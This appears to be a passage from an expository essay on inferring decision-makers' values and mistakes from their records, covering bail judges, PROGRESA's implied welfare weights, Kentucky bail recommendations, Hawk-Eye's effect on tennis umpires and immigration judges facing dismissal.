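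One approach describes each decision rule by its error rate for each of two groups and by how unequally it treats them. The fairness-accuracy frontier contains the rules that cannot be improved on one of these measures without getting worse on another. Because the data don't show whether detained defendants would have missed court, both the current rule's position and the frontier are uncertain. These uncertainties are connected, because whether a detained defendant would have missed court affects the error rates of every rule.

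We can sometimes tell which of two rules is more accurate without knowing what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose the rules make the same decision about every kind of defendant whom judges have ever detained, and differ only on kinds whom judges always release. The missing outcomes then add the same number of errors to both rules, so they don't affect the comparison.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for the case where accuracy is the share of correct decisions and fairness means that both groups receive the favourable decision at similar rates. They give a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current rule on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

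For other measures, they assume that among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to its value. Under this assumption, the data identify the frontier exactly, and they estimate it with a method based on inverse-propensity weighting. The assumption fails when judges have useful private information. Their October 2026 draft is theoretical, and they are still preparing applications to real data.

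### Treating agreement as an outcome

None of these methods helps much with people whom every judge detains. For these cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from the experts' decisions. They train a model to predict what experts will decide. When the model gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, they conclude that experts agree and use the experts' prediction in place of the missing outcome. In bail, where only release reveals the outcome, they would record a defendant whom all judges detain as someone who would have missed court.

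They tested the idea on a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. The outcome was whether the county placed the child outside the home within two years, which was known only for investigated reports. Adding the decisions that workers agreed on did not change overall accuracy, probably because there were few reports that workers almost always dismissed.

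The method did much better on a partly artificial version of the data, which De-Arteaga and colleagues had constructed so that workers' consistent dismissals were correct. A model trained only on observed outcomes predicted poorly for the reports that workers consistently dismissed, and the usual tests on investigated reports did not reveal the problem. The experiment measures the benefit of trusting experts who are right, but does not show whether real experts are right when they agree.

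*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, a later version of the proposal in the journal *Management Science*, argues more broadly that agreement among experts could supply information about payoffs missing from recorded outcomes, which often capture only part of what experts are trying to achieve. Child welfare call workers, for example, worry about many harms to children besides those that lead to removal from home. In clinical simulations and on child welfare data, combining experts' consistent decisions with recorded outcomes gave better predictions than using either alone.

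Incentives can also produce agreement, which this method would mistake for expertise. Suppose five judges all resemble the fearful judge in the earlier examples, whose threshold is 0.10 but would be 0.20 without the blame. Each of them detains every defendant with a 15% risk. The method would treat this as expert agreement and record 100 such defendants as 100 missed court dates, although only 15 would have occurred. If the court then protected its judges from the press and returned to a threshold of 0.20, a model trained on these labels would still advise detaining all 100, because its risk estimates would include the effect of the judges' fear. That effect would be hard to notice in a risk estimate.

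Some of this problem would remain even if judges did not fear blame. Judges with a threshold of 20% will all detain a defendant with a 25% risk, even though they believe the defendant would probably come to court. Their agreement shows that they think the risk is too high, not that they expect the person to abscond. Judges can also agree because the law requires a particular decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest defendants who are ineligible for bail as an example of consistent decisions, but judges who detain these people are following a rule and need not have predicted anything.

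How far to trust agreement among decision-makers depends on the direction of their incentive. A call worker who fears blame for overlooking abuse has a reason to investigate. If workers consistently dismiss a type of report despite that pressure, they are probably confident that the child is safe. Bail judges face pressure towards detention, so agreement among them on detention is much weaker evidence. Agreement among call workers to dismiss reports would lose its advantage if they also had too many calls to handle, because they would then share a reason to dismiss reports that take a long time to investigate.

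De-Arteaga and colleagues planned to study cases where experts agree because of shared misconceptions or biases. New York's judges may be an example. Kleinberg and colleagues found little disagreement between strict and lenient judges about how to rank defendants by their recorded characteristics, yet an algorithm using the same characteristics could improve on their decisions.

### Choosing the outcome

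Suppose a court knew what every detained defendant would have done if released, and used this to compare two rules on 100 defendants. The first rule releases 80 people, of whom 12 miss court. The second releases 70, of whom 8 miss court. The second rule prevents 4 more missed court dates but needlessly detains 6 more people. It is better only if a missed court date is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention.

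The court could not choose between the rules from this perfect information alone, even if it also knew that its judges' past decisions implied a ratio of 9 to 1. The judges would prefer the second rule if that ratio reflects their own values, but they would prefer the first if it mostly reflects fear of blame and their own values are 1 to 1. The New York simulations present the same choice, between 24.7% fewer missed court dates and 41.9% less detention, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave it to society's preferences.

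The comparison also depends on the choice to count missed court dates. A court that counted new arrests, or the jobs defendants lose while in jail, could rank the two rules differently using the same 100 people. Correcting for missing outcomes makes each score more accurate, but someone still has to choose which score to use and how much weight to give each kind of error.

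## Testing which values fit decisions and outcomes

A court could use its judges' past decisions to infer how much weight to give each kind of error. But if a judge is wrong about who is likely to miss court, the weights that best fit the decisions may not reflect anyone's values. So it helps to check first whether any values fit the decisions at all.

Rambachan developed a test that starts by assuming a judge knows how often defendants with the same recorded characteristics miss court, and may also have private information about individuals. A utility function in this test assigns a weight to each kind of error. If no combination of utility function and private information would make the judge's decisions the best available, Rambachan concludes that the judge makes systematic prediction mistakes.

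### Why some values always fit

Suppose a judge hears 200 defendants of the same race and age. Half have clean records and half have missed court before.

| | Clean record | Missed court before |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 50 |
| Released and missed court | 4 (5%) | 20 (40%) |
| Detained | 20 | 50 |

The judge detained 20 people from the safer group while releasing 50 from a group in which 40% of those released missed court. There are two ways to defend this apparent mistake.

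The judge might apply different values to the two groups. With a threshold of 0.10 for people with clean records and 0.45 for the others, the judge would consider a missed court date nine times as bad as a needless detention in the first group, but only about 1.2 times as bad in the second. These values would be strange, but they are consistent with the log.

Alternatively, the judge may have known from private information that all 20 detained defendants with clean records would abscond. The log cannot rule this out, because it has no data on what they would have done if released.

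Rambachan proves that either defence can justify any pattern of decisions. The first defence requires only that, in each group, the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as the released ones. Rambachan's result holds even though the researcher assumes a rational judge with accurate beliefs, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result allowed the decision-maker to be irrational in any way.

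### Finding a misranking

To make the question testable, Rambachan adds one assumption about values and one source of evidence about the missing outcomes.

Preference exclusion is the assumption that some recorded characteristics affect the judge's beliefs about risk but not how bad the judge considers each kind of error. In the example, a researcher might allow the judge's view of errors to depend on race and age but not on past missed court dates. The judge must then apply the same risk threshold to defendants of the same race and age, whether or not they have missed court dates before.

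The evidence comes from other judges. Suppose the court's most lenient judges release 98 of every 100 defendants with clean records, and 5 of those released miss court. Even if both detained defendants would also have missed court, the total would be 7 in 100. The rota gives our judge a similar mix of defendants, so at most 7 of this judge's 100 would miss court if all were released. Four of the people this judge released missed court, so at most 3 of the 20 detained, or 15%, would have done so.

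Neither defence now works. A judge with threshold t releases only people whose risk, given everything the judge knows, is at most t, so the average risk among released defendants can't exceed t. This means t must be at least 0.40. By the same reasoning, the average risk among detained defendants can't be below t, so t must be at most 0.15. No threshold meets both conditions, whatever the judge learned in the courtroom.

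Rambachan calls this a misranking. In general, among defendants who share the characteristics that may affect the judge's costs, some utility function fits the decisions exactly when

highest failure rate among released groups ≤ lowest upper bound among detained groups.

A misranking means that the judge could do better however they weigh missed court dates against needless detentions. Suppose the judge had detained ten of the released defendants who had missed court before, chosen at random, and released ten of the detained defendants with clean records. On average, this would have prevented 4 missed court dates and caused at most 1.5. Needless detentions among these twenty people would also have fallen, from at least 8.5 to 6.

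When a judge passes, the same inequality gives a range for the threshold. If the highest failure rate among released groups is 18% and the lowest upper bound among detained groups is 30%, the threshold lies between 0.18 and 0.30, and the judge's implied ratio lies between about 4.6 and 2.3 to 1. Passing shows only that some values and some private information could explain the decisions, so a judge who passes may still predict poorly.

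Unlike most leniency designs, the test allows judges to rank defendants differently and doesn't require extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone. But it depends on preference exclusion, which Rambachan suggests researchers can support in three ways. They can follow established practice, such as the common assumption in medical studies that a doctor's payoffs are the same for every patient. They can appeal to laws or social norms about what should not influence a decision. Or they can repeat the test with different exclusions and see whether the result changes.

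### New York's judges

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases in the New York City bail data, each of whom heard at least 5,000. The detailed results below come from the October 2022 version of the study and from Rambachan and Ludwig. Rambachan's 2024 article also reports that at least 20% of judges make mistakes.

Even with every recorded characteristic reduced to two values, the log contains 134,062 kinds of defendant, with about four cases of each. Rambachan therefore trained an algorithm on defendants whom other judges had released, and used its predictions to sort the 25 judges' defendants into ten risk groups. He then looked for judges whose released defendants in the riskier half missed court more often than their detained defendants in the safer half could have if released.

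| Characteristics that may affect the judge's costs | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction matters because each test has a 5% chance of a false failure, so testing 25 judges could easily produce one or two. The lowest corrected figure, 20%, is five of the 25 judges. It is a minimum, since judges who pass may make mistakes that the test can't detect. It also describes the busiest judges, who may differ from the other 240 in the data.

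Letting judges' preferences depend on more characteristics makes the test easier to pass, so in theory the failure rate should fall. The rise to 32% in the last row presumably comes from sorting defendants into different groups before comparing them.

Rambachan and Ludwig also tested other outcomes. When they counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure, at least 64% of judges failed the test. At least 20% failed when missed court dates, non-violent crimes and violent crimes were treated as three separate outcomes. This last check is weaker than it looks because, in the 2022 version's formula, the two costs attached to each outcome add up to 1, so the judge's choice depends only on the expected number of the three outcomes. A judge who predicts every risk correctly but considers violent crime far worse than missed court dates could still fail.

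The largest misrankings all involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest of the ten groups. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle six groups, every judge passed. They also calculated the share of each judge's decisions they would have to set aside for some utility function to fit the rest. Among judges who failed before the correction, the median share was 31% when the utility function could vary with race and age, and 24% when it could vary with race and the seriousness of the charge.

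The judges who failed appeared to underreact to risk, treating safe and risky defendants as more alike than they were. Rambachan measures this using odds, the chance of missing court divided by the chance of appearing. Suppose two groups have true risks of 80% and 20%, but the judge believes they are 67% and 33%. The true odds are 4 and 1/4, a 16-fold difference. The judge's odds are 2 and 1/2, a fourfold difference. Dividing the judge's difference by the true one gives 4/16, or 0.25, and any figure below 1 indicates underreaction. Beliefs of 75% and 43% would also give 0.25. The measure therefore shows how strongly beliefs respond to risk, but not whether they are too high or too low overall.

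Wherever the New York data were informative, the figure for these judges was below 1. Rambachan suggests that the judges may pay too little attention to defendants' recorded characteristics, but does not test this explanation.

### How much to automate

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. The answer depends on society's cost ratio and on what detained defendants would have done if released. Because those outcomes are missing, Rambachan compared the judges and the algorithm by the worst result for each that is consistent with the data.

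An algorithm that made every decision did better than these judges under most assumptions about how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date. But it did no better, or did worse, if a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad (about 3.3 to 1 down to 1.25 to 1 in the ratios used earlier). At some ratios, full automation reduced welfare by up to 25%. One explanation is that these judges made reasonable decisions about medium-risk defendants, using private information that the algorithm lacked. Full automation could also do worse than the judges who had passed the test.

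A more limited algorithm decided only the cases in the two safest and two riskiest groups and left the rest to the judges. It did at least as well as the judges at every cost ratio, and up to 20% better at some. These comparisons use worst-case results, so they do not guarantee an improvement: the judges' true results could exceed their worst case by more than the algorithm's do.

To decide whether to automate all its decisions, a court needs to know its intended ratio, meaning how much worse it considers a missed court date than a needless detention. Suppose the court intends a ratio of 2 to 1, but its judges' decisions imply 9 to 1 because the judges fear blame. Rambachan found that full automation brings no improvement over a range of ratios that includes 2 to 1 but not 9 to 1. A court that used 9 to 1 could therefore wrongly decide to automate everything. The limited algorithm doesn't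 carry this risk because the case for it does not depend on the ratio.

### When fear looks like a mistake

Preference exclusion can fail if blame depends on a characteristic that the researcher has assumed affects only beliefs.

A hypothetical judge estimates every risk correctly and has personal values of 4 to 1. Two kinds of defendant have the same race, age and type of charge. The first kind have missed court before over minor matters, and their risk is 18%. The second kind have steady jobs and a risk of 12%, but each has an old arrest for violence that a newspaper would certainly mention. If a defendant of the second kind misses court, blame adds 5 to the judge's loss, which makes the ratio 9 to 1. The judge's threshold is therefore 0.20 for the first kind and 0.10 for the second, so the judge releases the first and detains the second.

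Less fearful colleagues release nearly everyone of the second kind, so a researcher can tell that this group's risk is close to 12%. The judge therefore detains people with a 12% risk and releases people with an 18% risk. A researcher who assumed that old arrests affect only beliefs would see this as a misranking and conclude that the judge predicts risk badly.

The researcher would also find underreaction. The judge's thresholds imply ratios of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. If values can't differ between the two kinds of defendant, the gap must come from beliefs. If both thresholds were known exactly, Rambachan's measure would be 4/9, or about 0.44. Fear of blame can therefore produce the pattern found in New York if the press pays most attention to defendants who are likely to come to court.

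Rambachan and Ludwig describe their results as a joint test of accurate predictions and preference exclusion, so a judge can fail the test because either assumption is false. They give the case of a defendant's family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in the courtroom. If these make the defendant less likely to miss court and also make detention seem less bad to the judge, the judge can appear to make prediction mistakes. The old arrest in the example has the same effect, because blame makes release less attractive compared with detention.

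The result of the test depends on what determines the blame:

| Blame depends on | Result for a judge with accurate beliefs | What the researcher would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as it is the same for every failed release | passes | the judge is strict with everyone |
| A felony charge, which may affect costs | passes | the judge is stricter about felonies |
| An old arrest, which may affect only beliefs | can fail | the judge predicts badly |

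New York judges still failed the test when their values could vary with race and age, or with race and felony charges, so blame that depends only on those characteristics can't explain the failures. But blame probably depends on finer details, such as whether the defendant has violated a protection order. Researchers could let values vary with these details too, but each addition leaves fewer defendants to compare. If they allowed for every detail a newspaper might report, nearly any decision would pass the test, and fear of blame would become part of the judge's estimated values.

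The test is more useful when the exclusion comes from the law. If the law forbids judges to treat a missed court date as worse because the defendant has an old arrest, the fearful judge is violating the mandate, even though the judge's predictions are accurate. To check whether its judges follow the mandate, a court does not need to know whether fear or error led them away from it.

Choosing a remedy requires knowing whether a judge misjudges risk or detains defendants out of fear. Rambachan and Ludwig expect courts to use algorithms to advise judges, but their simulations assume that judges follow every recommendation. Advice could help a judge who misjudges risk, but a fearful judge already knows that the defendant is likely to return and would probably detain them anyway.

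### Who benefits and who is valued

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, used a similar approach to study the values implied by PROGRESA, a Mexican government programme. Launched in 1997, it gave poor households cash if they took their children to regular medical appointments or sent them to school. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score. A household may have ranked high because the programme gave more weight to its welfare, or because it stood to gain more from the money.

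Björkegren and colleagues describe the priority of household i as

w_i × (Σ b_j Δv_ij + a).

Here Δv_ij is how much the transfer improves outcome j for household i, and b_j is how much the programme values that outcome. The value of giving the money regardless of its effects is a, and the welfare weight w_i is how much the programme values household i's gains compared with another's.

Suppose the transfer is worth 3 units to one family and 2 to another. A programme that valued the two families' welfare equally would rank the first family higher. A programme that ranks them equally gives the first family's welfare two thirds as much weight as the second's. A programme could therefore rank the first family higher and still value its welfare less than the second's.

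Björkegren and colleagues estimated the gains using the programme's staggered introduction. Officials chose 320 villages at random to start in 1998, while another 186 waited until 2000. On average, the transfers raised household consumption by about 16% and reduced sickness among young children by 0.165 days per child, but had little effect on school attendance. Consumption rose most among Indigenous households. The researchers then looked for the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households, allowing for random error in the ranking.

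They also needed a form of preference exclusion, because welfare weights alone could otherwise explain the whole ranking. They assumed that a household's detailed mix of ages and sexes, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affected how much it gained but not the weight given to its welfare.

The table gives the results on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no difference and small values are close to percentage changes.

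| Characteristic | Priority in the original ranking | Welfare weight in the original ranking | Welfare weight in the 2003 ranking | Residents' preferred welfare weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.61 | −0.17 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each additional household member | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Head of household finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

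The programme gave indigenous households much higher priority, but after accounting for their larger gains, it appears to have given their welfare about 16% less weight than that of other households. If it had valued all households equally, their priority would have been 1.99 instead of 0.61. The programme also favoured larger and poorer households, and it gave households with a more educated head about half the weight of others.

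The negative weight on indigenous households is less certain than this suggests, because it becomes positive if the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, leave consumption out, or use each household's eligibility instead of its full rank. But in most versions the weight is still smaller than the ranking alone would imply. The safer conclusion is that larger gains explain much of the priority that indigenous households received.

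The programme also appears to have put more weight on consumption than the households themselves did. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that the designers may have worried that parents were not spending enough on their children. The original study discusses another possibility, that officials cared about neediness that the surveys did not record. If needier households also increased their consumption most, that concern would appear in the method's results as a preference for consumption.

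### Whose weights are they?

These weights are hard to attribute to the programme's designers, because nobody had to decide how much an indigenous family's welfare should count. To build the score, officials first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person. They then used a statistical model to predict this classification from characteristics such as housing, occupation and indigenous language. Village meetings later reviewed the lists and changed a few households' status.

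The designers also could not have known the gains that Björkegren and colleagues later estimated, because the surveys took place after payments began. If they expected every household to gain equally, by their own beliefs the ranking favoured indigenous households by 0.61. The welfare weight of −0.17 describes the programme's effects and could be the opposite of what its designers intended. Björkegren and colleagues accept that policymakers may have had different beliefs and suggest that officials could use the results to correct a policy that does not match their aims.

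The ranking also does not reflect the emphasis that policy documents placed on children's health and education. The estimated weights on these outcomes are small and imprecise. The designers may still have valued them, because families choose how to use the money and the estimates measure only how far the designers' values differ from the families' own. The designers also pursued health and education through conditions attached to the payments, but the analysis omits these conditions for simplicity.

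Political constraints could affect the weights too. Suppose officials wanted to favour indigenous households by 0.30 but feared accusations of ethnic favouritism and settled for 0.06. An analyst could recover only the 0.06 from the ranking, just as they could recover only the sum of values and blame from a judge's decisions. The same figure could come from a legal limit on what the score may include, or from officials who wanted 0.06 all along.

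For an audit, it may not matter who is responsible for the weights. Björkegren and colleagues note that researchers could also use their method when an allocation results from deliberation, with no single policymaker. They surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 and found that, unlike the original programme, residents wanted to give indigenous households slightly more weight. VoxDev suggests that a local organisation could present such a comparison at a public hearing, even without the government's cooperation.

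Someone who wants to know what the designers intended needs other evidence. Between the original score and the 2003 revision, the weight on indigenous households rose from −0.17 to +0.06. Officials may have changed their minds, responded to political pressure or updated the statistical model. Only records of how they drew up the two scores could show why the weight changed.

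## What happened when incentives changed

Mexican officials may have had several reasons to revise their poverty score, so it is hard to say why its implied weights changed. An incentive that changes on a known date gives clearer evidence. If decisions shift on that date, shift only in the cases the incentive affects, and shift back when the incentive ends, the decision-makers' own values probably stayed the same.

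Few real changes affect incentives alone. A new law or a wave of dismissals usually alters other things too, including which cases arrive and who decides them.

### Bail judges before an election

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections to keep their posts. An algorithm advised them whether to release or detain each defendant. The data cover 38,953 hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges were up for re-election in 2017.

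Angelova and colleagues followed both groups of judges from a year before the general election to a year after it. They then subtracted the change among the judges who were not on the ballot from the change among those who were, as in the earlier example of judges A and B. The two groups heard very similar cases. In each group, 43% of hearings involved a felony charge, the algorithm recommended detention 20% of the time, and defendants had an average of about 9.8 previous arrests.

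Angelova and colleagues report in an appendix that, over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and 88% of those it recommended releasing. These figures imply that about 57% of overrides were releases against the algorithm's advice.

Just before the election, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

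The return to normal is the most informative part of the result, because a judge who had come to think that these defendants were more dangerous, or that needless detention mattered less, would have had no obvious reason to change back after the vote. Crime coverage during the campaign might have temporarily raised judges' estimates of risk, but colleagues who were not on the ballot saw the same coverage. The simplest explanation is that a bad release hurt the candidates more before the vote than after it.

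Rates of missed court dates and new arrests changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. However, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. If the judges had raised the detention rate for the high-risk group by 10 percentage points, they would have detained 2 more people per 100 defendants. If 30% of those people would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, misconduct would have fallen by 0.6 cases per 100 defendants. The 17 judges heard about 865 cases per quarter, so a misconduct rate of 13% would typically vary by about 1.1 percentage points by chance.

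The extra detentions look like a distortion caused by incentives when measured against the judges' own values. They could still be closer to what the law called for, because the judges were ignoring the algorithm less often.

### Cover from blame in Kentucky

An election makes a bad release more damaging to a judge, but an official recommendation can make it less damaging because the judge can point to the recommendation in defense. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls this reputational cover and looks for it in Kentucky, which added recommendations to the risk scores judges already had.

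Pretrial officers in Kentucky scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using a checklist that included missed court dates and pending cases. They could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to go free. A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail (Albright calls this "lenient bail") for everyone with a low or moderate score. Officers calculated the scores as before. A judge could override the recommendation just by giving a reason such as "flight risk".

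Recommending lenient bail for scores below 14 was a value judgment that did not follow from the scores alone. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges had previously given lenient bail to only 32% of all defendants. Matching that practice would have meant recommending lenient bail only for scores below 4.

Albright uses this history to test two theories of how recommendations affect judges. If a recommendation only conveys information about risk, it should have no effect here, because judges already knew the risk level. If it protects judges from blame, they should become more lenient only in the cases where it applies.

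| Defendant's score | Prediction if recommendations only inform | Prediction if recommendations provide cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate | no change | more lenient bail | up 15 percentage points, from 31% |
| High | no change | no change | almost no change |

In the threshold model, cover reduces the blame b. The judge whose own values are 4 to 1 and who fears blame worth 5 has an implied ratio of 9 and a threshold of 0.10. If a recommendation removes 3 units of that blame, the ratio falls to 6 and the threshold rises to about 0.14. The judge will now release a defendant with a 12% risk, despite having learned nothing new about that person.

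Albright also estimated the effect for defendants close to the cutoff of 14. After the law took effect, those just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Part of this gap had other causes. Judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for the defendants below the cutoff, who were also less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, which leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Among defendants with a score of 14, 16% got lenient bail, so the recommendation increased the rate by about 40%.

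That estimate could be slightly too high. Before the law, officers did not have to mention the risk level, so some judges may have started hearing it only when they started hearing the recommendation. To estimate how often judges already used the risk level, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

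New information could therefore have mattered in the other 20%. The "moderate" label can account for at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, so hearing it for the first time explains at most 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 30 to 40%. This assumes that judges who had not used the levels would have responded to them as their colleagues did. Albright's earlier version, from November 2024, reported only the 40% figure.

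A simpler check gave a similar answer. Any judge could see that defendants with only misdemeanour charges and a score of zero were low risk, yet lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results are strong evidence against the theory that recommendations work only by informing judges. The evidence that they work by giving judges cover from blame is weaker. Judges could see from the law what the legislature wanted, and a conscientious judge might have deferred to that without thinking about blame. Recommendations can also work as defaults that people are reluctant to depart from, an idea that Albright and others credit to a model by McLaughlin and Spiess. Cover, deference and defaults all predict more lenient bail for low and moderate scores. One way to distinguish cover from the other two would be to check whether the effect was larger where judges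 had more blame to fear, such as in cases involving violence.

Besides changing bail, the law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because the people police still arrested for them might have been unusual.

If cover does explain the change, the later decisions narrow the range of values the judges could have held. The judge in the example has an implied ratio of 6 after the recommendation. That 6 includes the effect of any blame the judge still expects, so the judge's own ratio is at most 6, where the earlier decisions allowed anything up to 9. This limit doesn't hold if judges also begin to fear criticism for ignoring a lenient recommendation, since that fear could account for part of the fall in the ratio.

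Departures from a recommendation seem to attract criticism, at least when they are lenient. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The judges facing re-election may have had similar attacks in mind when they stopped overriding advice to detain.

More lenient bail did not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed recommendations. One possible reason for the small effect is that some defendants would have paid the money anyway, so dropping the requirement for them changes the logged decision but not the jail population.

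### Tennis umpires under review

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studies how tennis umpires reacted when players gained the right to challenge their calls. Umpires' mistakes are easier to identify than judges', because a ball lands either in or out, while it is often debatable whether a judge should have released someone. Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras that reconstructs where each ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm, settles the challenge on a large screen in front of the crowd.

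Professional tournaments introduced these challenges from March 2006. Some had installed the cameras earlier, so the researchers know where balls landed both with and without the threat of review. They compared 589 matches played under review with 109 played before it. Unlike a bail log, these records show the correct call for every ball, whatever the umpire decided. Umpires also have little private information that could justify a different call.

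Under the rules, wrongly calling a ball out is more awkward than wrongly calling it in. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the reversal normally settles who won the point. But an out call stops play, so if the ball was good, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision too.

| Calls | Change in mistakes under review, in percentage points |
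|---|---|
| Balls up to 20 mm out, called in | +8.6 |
| Balls up to 20 mm in, called out | −4.1 |
| All balls within 100 mm of the line | −1.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Serves within 20 mm of the line | +7.3 |

So umpires moved towards the mistake that is easier to correct. It is less clear whether they became more accurate overall. *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), Kellogg Insight's summary of an early version of the research, reported that mistakes fell by 8%. The 1.1-point fall in the latest version is about the same size, but it could be due to chance.

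The estimates of what umpires cared about have changed even more. The February 2024 version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, concluded that umpires cared twice as much about mistaken "out" calls once they faced review. By February 2025, Almog and colleagues had reduced this to 37% more. The November 2026 version covers the same number of matches as the 2024 version but does not estimate how much weight umpires gave each kind of mistake. The shift in calls has remained through these revisions, but the estimated size of the shift in weights depends on a model of how umpires pay attention and what they want to avoid.

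Review also changed the harm that umpires' mistakes did to players, so even a reliable estimate would not show that umpires were protecting themselves. For close calls, challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. If corrected mistakes did no harm, the expected harm of a mistaken "in" call would fall to 0.662 of its former level, and that of a mistaken "out" call to 0.784. An umpire who cares only about a fair match, and considers both mistakes equally bad if they stand, should then give mistaken "out" calls 18% more weight than mistaken "in" calls. If a corrected "out" call still does half the harm, because it interrupted the rally, the figure rises to 35%, which is close to the 2025 estimate even though this umpire has no fear of embarrassment.

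Umpires' reactions within a match are harder to explain this way. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, umpires became less likely to make the same kind of mistake on later close calls. Their response to each additional reversal was 8.9 percentage points larger when they had wrongly called a ball out. An umpire who wanted only fair results and already knew the review rules would have no reason to change after a single reversal.

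Either embarrassment or learning would explain the reaction. Umpires called "in" 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line before review was introduced, and 49.0% afterward. Almog and colleagues note that research on vision also suggests people tend to see such balls as out. Umpires may have learned from public corrections to allow for this bias, which would be a change in beliefs.

The comparison over time also has a weakness, since nearly all the matches without review came before those with it. When the researchers considered only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the gap between the changes on either side of the line fell from 14.5 to 10.2 percentage points, and chance could explain the smaller gap. However, a tennis official told them that umpires' training had not changed substantially and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Almog and colleagues also cite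 research on baseball's 2026 challenge system that found similar shifts in umpires' thresholds.

The change in behaviour matters for anyone who uses old decisions to predict how a new system will perform. Applying Hawk-Eye's corrections to the calls umpires made before review was introduced would leave 10.2 mistakes per 100 close calls. The actual number was 9.0 because umpires had changed how they made calls.

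### Immigration judges and the threat of dismissal

US immigration judges work for the Department of Justice, which can dismiss them. *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), by the nonpartisan research organisation TRAC, counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or 38% of the judges employed just before those two years. Under President Biden, about 5% left each year. In June 2026, judges granted asylum in 5.5% of cases.

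Turnover explains part of the fall. Suppose a court has two judges with equal caseloads, one granting asylum in 80% of cases and the other in 20%. If the government replaces the first with one who also grants 20%, the court's rate falls from 50% to 20%, although neither original judge has changed how they decide. Real judges can differ this much. Schuettler reports that one New York judge granted asylum or other relief in 91.6% of cases and another granted asylum in 29%, although nearly all the asylum seekers before both judges had lawyers.

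By fiscal year 2026, 43% of the judges deciding asylum cases had served before President Trump took office. Some of the new judges were military lawyers on temporary assignment. According to Associated Press figures collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the military lawyers ordered removal in 78% of cases, compared with 63% for other judges.

TRAC followed the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021. The average increase was 33 percentage points, and the median was 28. Replacing judges can't directly explain this result, because TRAC compared each judge's decisions with that same judge's earlier ones.

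Some judges say they felt the pressure. Emmett Soper, a judge in Virginia whom the administration fired, told the news outlet NOTUS that the same facts often allow either a grant or a denial. When a judge is under threat in such a case, Soper said, "it's only human to be cognizant of that". Becoming stricter doesn't guarantee that a judge will keep the job. *Trump Administration Fires Two More New York City Immigration Judges* (Taft, 2026) describes two judges who were fired even though their denial rates had risen after the 2024 election.

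But fear of dismissal is only one possible cause of the 33-point increase:

- The law changed. Romo (2026), in *Trump effectively ended asylum*, lists an asylum ban and new legal tactics alongside the firings, and reports that the Supreme Court will consider whether some of the changes deny people due process. A judge who faithfully applies narrower rules will deny more claims.
- The cases may have changed. TRAC warns that denial rates also depend on the types of case a judge hears, on asylum seekers' nationality, and on whether they have a lawyer or are in detention.
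- The courts have less support. By February 2026, about 75% of the attorneys who advise judges had left, according to OPB, and the courts have since decided record numbers of asylum cases.
- Grant rates were already falling. They dropped from over 50% earlier in Biden's term to 32% at the end of it, before the dismissals began.

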